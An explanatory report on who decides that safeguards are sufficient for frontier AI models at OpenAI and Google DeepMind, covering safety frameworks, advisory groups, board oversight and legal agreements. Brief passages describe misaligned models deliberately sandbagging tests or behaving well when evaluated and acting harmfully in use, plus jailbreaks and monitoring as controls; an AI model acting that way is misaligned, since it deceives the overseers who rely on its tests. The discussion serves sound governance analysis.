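# Who Decides That Safeguards Are Sufficient at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

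## What it means to declare safeguards sufficient

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will look for dangerous capabilities in its strongest models and what protections it will add when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies committed to writing their own frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve published frameworks, including those of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models.

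The frameworks deal with severe harm and leave everyday faults to other policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The company tracks three ways a model might contribute to it: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers large-scale manipulation and models that undermine human control. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, sets a much lower threshold for harm of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident.

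OpenAI and Google DeepMind often revise their safety frameworks. OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and was rewriting it by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. Both companies make the same basic promise not to release a sufficiently dangerous model until its safeguards are good enough, but the promise does not specify who judges the safeguards or by what measure.

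### From test to decision

Developers name the steps differently but follow much the same order. Google DeepMind lists risk identification (working out what could go wrong), inherent risk assessment (testing the model against a threshold), risk mitigation (adding safeguards), residual risk assessment (estimating the risk that is left) and risk acceptance determination (deciding whether to accept that risk).

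Testers try to find out what the model could do for a determined person, which may be much more than it does for an ordinary customer. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people outside the company may later find ways to make the same model do more.

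Staff then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing routes to severe harm and must have adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold opens an unprecedented route to severe harm and must have adequate safeguards during development too. Google DeepMind's main threshold is the Critical Capability Level. In April 2026, the company added a lower one, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Because thresholds describe the model without safeguards, a company can still release a model that crosses one, but it must add safeguards.

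Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, limit access to vetted customers, and protect the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work. Someone who stole the weights could remove the other safeguards. For each safeguard, OpenAI's own staff decide how to measure its effectiveness and how effective it should be.

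OpenAI's staff estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and record it in a Safeguards Report with any notable limitations of the evidence. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written safety cases, but they know far more about how their systems fail than AI developers do. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those fields. For now, whether a safety case for an AI model is accepted depends a good deal on who judges it.

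### An invented example

A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. A developer has built a model that gives novices real help with a known biological threat. With its safeguards on, the model refuses 97 of 100 harmful test requests. A rival already sells a model of similar ability with weaker safeguards. May the developer release its model?

The early steps are fairly straightforward. A model that gives novices real help to create a known biological threat closely fits the wording of OpenAI's High threshold. Under Google DeepMind's rules, the model would reach the Critical Capability Level if the likely harm was severe, or the Tracked Capability Level if it was only significant. Either company would have to apply safeguards and estimate the remaining risk.

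The figure of 97 is harder to interpret than it looks, and both an advocate and an opponent of release could cite the test in support. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, a person who tried 23 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and a person who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance. But real attempts are not independent, and a good monitoring system might close the account after the fifth. The sample is also small. With three failures in 100, the true failure rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 8%. The significance of the result also depends on what the three answers contained and whether the testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

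Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what other available models already create. If a novice can get the same help elsewhere, the developer can argue that one more model changes little. Google DeepMind lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors in its ordinary assessment of misuse. OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements in response to a rival only if it finds that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

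The argument from marginal risk has some merit, since a safeguard on one model does little good if people can simply use another. But every developer can make this argument about every other, and protection across the industry could then fall towards the level of the least careful developer. OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent this, though it still leaves OpenAI to judge whether its own safeguards are stronger.

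### The judgment of "adequate"

A promise not to release a model without adequate safeguards is only as strict as the company's standard for "adequate". OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no numerical threshold. Google DeepMind will deem its mitigations adequate if the evidence suggests that they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level", but it does not define "acceptable". It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and says that mitigations should be proportionate, balancing safety with innovation.

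According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frontier safety frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds found in aviation and nuclear power. Regulators in those fields can check whether the estimated chance of an accident is above or below a stated figure, but nobody could do this for the invented model because its developer's rules would contain no such figure.

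Developers have a reasonable case for qualitative thresholds. Microsoft defends them in its framework on the ground that understanding of these risks is still evolving, and a number fixed too early may well be wrong. The experience of xAI, the maker of the Grok models, partly supports this case, because it shows that a number settles very little unless the rule also specifies what testers must count. Under its rules of August 2025, xAI would accept the risk of deployment if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The invented model, which answered 3 in 100, would pass. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI did not specify whether the rate included jailbreaks, and a model that refuses a blunt question may answer a disguised one. xAI has since issued a new framework, effective 30 June 2026.

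The more flexible the standard, the more the outcome depends on the person applying it. At an AI company, that person usually has a product waiting and a competitor who has already launched. This pressure doesn't prove bad faith, but it is a common reason for organisations to give someone else a say in the decision.

### Advice, oversight and veto

An adviser reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the decision-maker is free to reject. Advice can still influence the decision, particularly when it is in writing, because a chief executive who overrules it will have to answer for that if something goes wrong. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that assesses safeguards, has this advisory role.

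Someone with oversight after the fact can review a decision that others have already made, and perhaps reverse it. Reversal can work reasonably well for a model that customers use over the internet, because the company can switch the model off. But this does not undo harm already done, and if the company has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. The overseer's power also depends a good deal on when they learn of the decision. A board committee that learns of a release a week ahead and has the evidence may be able to stop it, while one that learns on launch day can only deal with the consequences.

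If someone holds a veto, the model can't be released until they agree. If there is only an adviser or overseer, the release goes ahead even if they say nothing.

A safety officer may have a formal veto but still depend on the chief executive whose launch is at stake for their job and next promotion. In the strict sense, an outside check is a review or veto held by someone whom the developer's management does not appoint and cannot overrule.

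### Five questions for comparing companies

Five questions bring out the differences between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose policy serves as the point of comparison.

1. Who decides, and who appoints them?
2. How definite is the standard?
3. Can anyone not answerable to the chief executive block a release beforehand?
4. Do outsiders see the evidence before the decision?
5. Can the decider rewrite the rule?

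METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes company frameworks that differ widely on who decides. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist. Microsoft gives it to executive officers or their delegates. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives it to the board or the board's risk management committee. Google DeepMind refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so a reader cannot tell who its members are or who appoints them.

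A definite standard would state, before the results come in, what testers measure, how hard they attack the safeguards, and what result counts as failure. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends setting clear thresholds for when a model needs heightened safeguards and explaining why they were chosen. Such thresholds help developers decide when to add safeguards, but it is harder to define when those safeguards are sufficient.

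A committee with an impressive name may have no independence. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board with four members: the company's top lawyer, the head of technology risk, and the two executives in charge of responsible AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, gave G42 90% for having a risk committee at management level. The score is fair for what the criterion measures, but all four members are company officers, and the score is no evidence that any of them could stop a launch the chief executive wanted.

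The timing of outsiders' access matters as much as its extent. An independent biologist might change the decision by studying the invented model's three failures before it is made, but can only criticise it after reading about them in a report on release day. Letting outsiders test a model also differs from showing them the company's case that its safeguards are sufficient, since a tester may find a weakness and never learn how much weight the company gave it. OpenAI states that it "may" seek expert input on whether mitigations are sufficient, which leaves the choice with the company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks also remain limited, in part because public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.

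All twelve companies in METR's survey provide for changes to their frameworks, which they need to do while the science is still developing. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise its rules again before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. It was revising them in August 2026, as a model called Astra neared that threshold for cybersecurity, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met it. Revising the rules at that point doesn't necessarily loosen them. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. But under the 2025 framework, changes to the rules go through the same process as release decisions, in which the advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Suppose the developer of the invented model had set a pass mark of 99 refusals in 100. It could improve the safeguards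 until the model reached 99, or it could lower the mark to 97. If the same person can approve either option, the pass mark limits what the company can release only while that person chooses to keep it.

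## OpenAI's written rule: an advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, first examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

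These rules come from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, which OpenAI promised to review at least once a year. According to Constantin, most of the framework dates from December 2023, and by August 2026 the company had concluded that it no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was still using the existing framework when it classified its Astra model as Critical on 1 September. No successor appears to have come out by early December 2026, so version 2 seems to remain in force, alongside several documents that OpenAI added during 2026.

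### From the first test to the final decision

Version 2 covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company. It also covers agents that only staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for example because OpenAI publishes the weights. In unclear cases the SAG decides whether the framework applies, and a model outside the framework needs no recommendation.

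Staff first run automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to show that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities. The SAG also considers how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not settle its conclusion.

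If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, staff start on its safeguards without waiting for the formal finding. They list the plausible ways the release could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each. They also set an efficacy threshold for every safeguard, the level of performance it has to reach. They treat malicious users separately from misaligned models, which might cause harm without anyone asking them to.

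The efficacy thresholds are the closest thing in the procedure to a pass mark, but OpenAI sets them for each release, and version 2 does not require the company to publish them. An outsider who learns that a safeguard met its threshold may not know how demanding the threshold was.

The Safeguards Report matches each route to severe harm with the safeguards meant to block it and the evidence that they work. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse those it built for earlier models. After weighing the report against the model's capabilities and the risks they create, the SAG can make one of three findings:

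1. It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, and recommends release.
2. It wants further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
3. It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends better ones or different conditions of release.

The list does not include a plain recommendation against release. If the SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, its task is to propose changes that would make them sufficient. OpenAI also asks it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. This is sensible advice for a committee that wants people to listen to it, but it also makes release the expected outcome.

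All SAG recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". Leadership can approve or reject them, and it makes the final decision to accept any residual risk. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the risk, but the chief executive also decides whether it has done so. A chief executive could therefore release a model against the SAG's advice without necessarily breaking the framework, but would clearly break it by releasing a model while agreeing that the risk was still too high.

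The written rule is stricter for Critical models. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had not written that standard, so a halt would last until it did. The chief executive also has the final say on changes to the framework.

### Who sits on the Safety Advisory Group

Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. The framework does not provide for a majority vote, so if the members disagree, the SAG's recommendation may be the view of one person chosen by the executive who will receive it.

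OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some experience in the group. But a member who has resisted an important launch will need leadership's support within a year to stay on. Members may still hold their position, and a chief executive who wants good advice has reason to reappoint people who disagree, though the arrangement doesn't protect them from a chief executive who doesn't want such advice.

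OpenAI also specifies that leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation, and that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This means the SAG cannot hold up a release by failing to report, and its requests for more tests delay a release only if leadership is willing to wait.

Version 2 allows decisions without the SAG even when there is no emergency. A company may need to act before a committee can meet, for instance to withdraw a model that proves dangerous, but Version 2 has a fast track for urgent cases.

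The SAG has some influence that leadership can't easily remove. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and determine what staff test for. OpenAI also records its decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. A chief executive who overruled the SAG would probably have to explain the decision to some well-informed colleagues. The public gets less information, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary, but not the SAG's recommendation.

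The SAG also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team the previous month. The team had assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

OpenAI's standard applies only to severe harm, with the threshold for casualties set in the thousands. OpenAI says it set the threshold that high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. If a model increased the likelihood of an attack that would kill 200 people, OpenAI would normally have to address that under its other safety policies.

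To become a tracked category, a capability must also create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible to bring about in the same way with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. The objection has some force, because Version 2 has no High or Critical threshold for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, although sandbagging could spoil the tests for everything else. OpenAI instead listed it among separate "research categories" for further study. But a threshold for something nobody can measure would be hard to apply, and OpenAI does ask its testers to allow for sandbagging when they interpret results.

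For each plausible known route to severe harm, OpenAI must be able to support at least one claim about why its safeguards are enough. OpenAI lists three possible claims about malicious users:

- Robustness: users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, because it refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring: some users may get help, but OpenAI will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
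- Trust-based access: the people who can use the model will not use it to cause severe harm.

OpenAI can make five claims to argue that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient: the model cannot carry out the harmful task alone, it reliably applies human values, it follows instructions that rule out the harm, oversight will catch the harm, or the system around the model leaves it no means of acting.

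Because one good claim can be enough, a model with mediocre refusals could qualify if its monitoring is good. That is reasonable in principle, since what matters is whether the harm happens. The difficulty is deciding when a claim has enough evidence. OpenAI suggests measuring how much effort expert attackers need to defeat the refusals, how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices. It sets no thresholds for these measures and describes the whole list as illustrative.

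Suppose the members of the SAG agree that a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 5,000 people. The expected toll is one death every two years. One member thinks this is acceptable for a model that will speed up medical research, while another thinks no product justifies that chance of 5,000 deaths. They agree on the facts, but they can't determine who is right from the phrase "sufficiently minimize."

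*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, promised "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, thought version 2 explained more clearly than version 1 how tests and safeguards fit together, and he welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he objected that OpenAI never made clear what level of assurance would be enough, which left the framework with little force as a commitment. He argued that a company should sufficiently minimize the risk from any dangerous capability, so the phrase doesn't specify what High capability in particular requires.

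Stein-Perlman worried most about the claims concerning misaligned models. OpenAI suggests that testers could support some of these claims by looking for bad behaviour in tests and in the record of earlier models. But a model trying to evade its safeguards might behave well in every test and take a harmful action only rarely once in use. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence, and version 2 does not specify how much other evidence OpenAI would need.

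OpenAI relies on what it calls "holistic judgment" partly because its automated tests measure proxies for dangerous abilities, and some are better designed than others. OpenAI explained in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't show that it has. Judgment can also make the company more careful than its scores require. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule out the possibility.

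These are good reasons for not letting a test score alone decide whether a model is dangerous, but weaker ones for leaving the standard for safeguards open. OpenAI could, for example, require 95% confidence that a skilled team given 200 hours could not get past the safeguards. It would still need judgment to decide whether the evidence supported that much confidence, and it might have to revise the figure as it learned more. But the SAG and the chief executive would judge against the same requirement, and other people could argue about whether it was strict enough. Stein-Perlman's criticism therefore holds even if one accepts OpenAI's case for judgment.

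### When a rival has released a similar model

Before OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a rival, the rival must have released a High or Critical system without comparable protections, and OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI must then meet the three conditions on overall risk, public acknowledgement and staying more protective than the rival. It also promises to share information that supports the comparison.

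Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause permits weaker safeguards but does not waive them, so it is narrower than that report suggests. OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival, but this does not set a fixed minimum. If the rival's safeguards stop half of all attacks, OpenAI could meet this condition by stopping slightly more than half. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself. Of these conditions, outsiders can easily check only whether OpenAI made the public acknowledgement.

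In its ordinary assessment of whether safeguards are sufficient, the SAG also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold and on public evidence about their safeguards. The duty to make an announcement does not apply here. As the framework is written, the SAG could find fairly weak safeguards sufficient partly because similar help was already on sale elsewhere, and OpenAI would not have to describe this as lowering its standard.

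### Outside testing is optional

Under Version 2, outsiders can test a model's capabilities, attack its safeguards and give the SAG an expert opinion, all at OpenAI's discretion. The company will arrange outside tests of capabilities if it "deems" that a release warrants them and they are available and feasible. Similar conditions apply to tests of safeguards. The SAG "may opt" to seek an independent opinion, which then becomes part of its evidence, but OpenAI can release a High model without one.

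OpenAI has gone further than the rule requires. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study or test AI models, would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They are to work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This should give them a much closer view than outside testers usually get, but Version 2 still gives no outsider a vote on a release.

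### The invented model under OpenAI's rule

After the SAG had placed the hypothetical model at the High threshold, staff would list the routes to severe harm, such as a novice finding a jailbreak, a banned customer opening new accounts, or a thief stealing the weights. Version 2 allows staff to set the efficacy threshold for refusals at either 95% or 99%. The model refuses 97 times in 100, so it would pass at 95% but fail at 99%.

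The staff might also rely on monitoring. Suppose the monitor catches nine in ten of the model's harmful answers early enough to prevent harm. If the two safeguards fail independently, about 3 in 1,000 harmful requests get past both. But a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the monitor. In the worst case, the monitor misses all of those answers, and 3 in 100 harmful requests still get through. The Safeguards Report should mention this limitation, and the SAG would have to decide how much it matters.

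The wording of version 2 supports three different recommendations. A cautious SAG would ask for a larger test that included jailbreaks. A more worried one would find the safeguards insufficient and recommend that only vetted laboratories get the model's full help with biology. A more relaxed one could conclude from the rival's less protected model that the baseline risk was already high, and recommend release.

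If the SAG recommended restricting the model to vetted laboratories, the chief executive could follow the advice, or decide that monitoring was sufficient and release the model to everyone. If the SAG asked for more tests, the chief executive could decline to wait for them. Any of these choices would follow OpenAI's procedure. The SAG could not delay the launch, and only the board could overrule the chief executive.

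### What changed from the 2023 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) already gave the final decision to the chief executive or someone they designated, and did not let the SAG block a decision by delaying it. It differs from the later version mainly in the standard for release and the role of people outside management.

Under the 2023 rules, staff rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after OpenAI added safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below. The rules therefore allowed OpenAI to release a model with high-risk abilities if its safeguards brought the rating down to medium. Fortune contrasted these rules with OpenAI's new willingness to release "high risk" models, but the difference is partly a matter of wording.

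Even so, the old version specified the result that safeguards had to achieve. In biology, a model rated high if it meaningfully helped anyone with basic training to create a known threat, so a model that still gave such help with its safeguards on could not be released. Staff were to check this by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. OpenAI dropped this method in 2025, calling it "flawed". The criticism was reasonable, because a model that refuses the test questions will score low even if a jailbreak published the next day restores all its abilities. Examining each safeguard separately is a better way to find weaknesses. But OpenAI also dropped the medium ceiling and replaced it with "sufficiently minimize".

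The 2023 version also said that qualified, independent third parties "will" audit the ratings, at intervals set by the SAG or when leadership or the board requested it. Version 2 makes outside evaluation optional. It also leaves out the 2023 condition that leadership consult the board when appointing the SAG.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published its legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May and wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. For details of how OpenAI governs releases, the new document refers readers to the appendix in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework that gives the chief executive the final decision.

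The standard is worded differently but is no more exact. OpenAI may release a model if the residual risk is within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins". If the risk is higher, the company must add measures that "sufficiently minimize" it. Version 2 used that same phrase, so the new wording does not clarify how much risk is acceptable.

The framework usefully requires OpenAI to document why it considers the risk from a model acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. For instance, if the justification for the invented model relied on the monitor catching nine in ten harmful answers, OpenAI could specify the catch rate at which it would have to reconsider.

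Changing the Frontier Governance Framework also involves more people than changing version 2. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates, and material ones go to the board's safety committee and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for compliance in the EU. OpenAI must publish the changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. The subsidiary's directors also oversee systemic risk for EU purposes.

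### Safety cases for training

Version 2 deals mainly with the decision to release a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for an earlier decision, whether to continue a large reinforcement learning run. In this stage of training, a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any such run at the frontier.

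Several senior leaders should review the safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, lists the reviewers as the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. On paper, this is a much stronger power than the SAG has over releases.

Under the guidelines, a run should also pause automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time. Version 2, by contrast, allows leadership to go ahead with a release without hearing from the SAG. The senior leaders in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and ifeng.com (凤凰网) reported that this should count in their performance reviews. That gives them a personal reason to take the safety case seriously, which they may otherwise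 lack when they have a training schedule to keep.

However, all the reviewers are OpenAI executives, so their veto is an internal check. The guidelines are also recommendations that OpenAI had begun to put into practice and expected to revise. In September it was still working on a framework to codify them, so it was unclear whether the chief executive could override a veto. The guidelines do not change who approves a release. The equivalent document for a release is the Safeguards Report, and the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision.

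### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's development and use into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post. The review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

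The review before internal deployment addresses the serious damage a misaligned model could do before any customer uses it. During research, OpenAI keeps a model in an isolated environment because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff start using the model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment, and how easily staff can monitor it, before letting it out of isolation. Version 2 already covered some internal uses, but its clearest requirement for safeguards against misaligned models applied to large-scale internal use of models with High cybersecurity capability.

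The SAG has a limited role in these reviews. It "may" check the decisions made at each stage, according to 日本時事新聞, and the board's safety committee oversees them. The SAG has a firmer role after something has gone wrong. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and if staff disagree, the SAG decides.

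## OpenAI's board committee and its power to stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a group of directors on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, can stop the release of a model that the chief executive has decided to release. Its clearest authority to do so comes from promises that OpenAI made to two state attorneys general in October 2025. The company's Preparedness Framework gives the committee much less authority.

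Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI gives the SSC "visibility into processes". The committee can review decisions and require reports and information from the chief executive, but the board, not the committee, may reverse a decision or order a different course. Management doesn't have to bring a release to the committee or wait for its answer. If this were the only rule, the SSC would have to persuade the rest of the board to stop a release.

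### How the committee separated from management

OpenAI formed the committee on 28 May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), less than ten days after it dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people (Fortune, 2024). Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, led the committee. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, who as chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

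Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, followed in August. OpenAI still listed Altman and some of the company's technical experts as members at that point.

After the review, in September 2024, Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Senior management would now brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. According to The Decoder, the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". In February 2025, however, OpenAI wrote in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* that the committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, without mentioning the full board.

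The newest member, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. He helped develop the method of training models on human feedback while at OpenAI, left in 2021, and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. None of the members OpenAI has named since Altman left the committee is an executive of the company. The nonprofit's board decides which of its directors sit on the committee. The agreements with the attorneys general made Kolter the initial chair but set no terms of office and do not protect members from removal.

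### What OpenAI promised Delaware and California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a for-profit business that the nonprofit controlled. It then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because attorneys general supervise charities. In the final plan, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

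In a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October, OpenAI agreed that the SSC can require safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among her conditions for not objecting to the restructuring.

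The committee's power to stop a release extends beyond the Preparedness Framework, which covers only severe harm. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns also included chatbots' effect on people's mental health (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

Several other terms are meant to keep the committee apart from the business:

- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the for-profit company.
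- The chair can attend all the for-profit board's meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors get.
- On safety and security, the for-profit's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and may not weigh the financial interests of stockholders.

Delaying a release can be expensive, and directors of an ordinary company might worry that shareholders would object to losing a quarter's revenue over a risk that never materialised. OpenAI's directors can answer that their company's charter forbids them to take the revenue into account.

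If the chief executive decided to release the invented model to everyone because its 97% refusal rate passed the 95% threshold that staff had set, the SSC could still insist on 99% or restrict the model to vetted laboratories. It would not have to show that anyone had broken the Preparedness Framework. But neither agreement specifies how much risk should lead the committee to act, so the standard is no more definite than it was before.

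### Who can enforce the promises

California has the clearer route to enforcement, because the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes under the memorandum and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. OpenAI must also give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". OpenAI must give her advance notice of significant changes in governance. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, quoted her as saying that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

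The agreements protect the committee's power to halt a release better than they protect the public from a committee that approves releases too easily. An attorney general would have a fairly simple complaint if OpenAI released a model that the committee had halted, or quietly took away the committee's power to halt releases. Acting against the committee for approving a dangerous model after reviewing it would be much harder. Directors owe the nonprofit duties of loyalty and care, but courts are generally reluctant to second-guess directors who have made an informed decision in good faith.

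The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up. OpenAI would have to give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agreed to a change of control. The memorandum provides for the attorney general's office to meet regularly with the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee and senior people from the company, but it does not provide for meetings with the SSC.

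### Whether a release has to wait for approval

In the memorandum, OpenAI promised a contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit that would give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean that the company needs the committee's consent before each major release, or that a release can go ahead unless the committee refuses. The contract would presumably settle the matter, but OpenAI only had to send the attorney general a copy and does not appear to have published it.

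Whether the committee must approve a release or can only intervene to stop one would matter if its members were slow or divided. Suppose management briefs them on Monday about a launch planned for Thursday, and they still can't agree by Wednesday night. The company has to postpone the launch if it needs their consent, but the launch goes ahead if they only have the power to intervene.

According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch report, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. Kolter made a more modest claim to the Associated Press, that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He added that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had, which matches the memorandum's description of the approval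 right as "consistent with current practice".

The Preparedness Framework, which predates the agreements, does not require the SSC to approve each release, and neither does the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. The public evidence more strongly suggests that the SSC can block a release than that every release needs its approval.

### What the committee can find out

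The SSC gets most of its evidence from the managers whose decisions it reviews, but it can demand more. Under the memorandum, the for-profit must also give the nonprofit reasonable access to its models, research and employees free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. In principle, the SSC could use this access to have someone else test a model before a launch.

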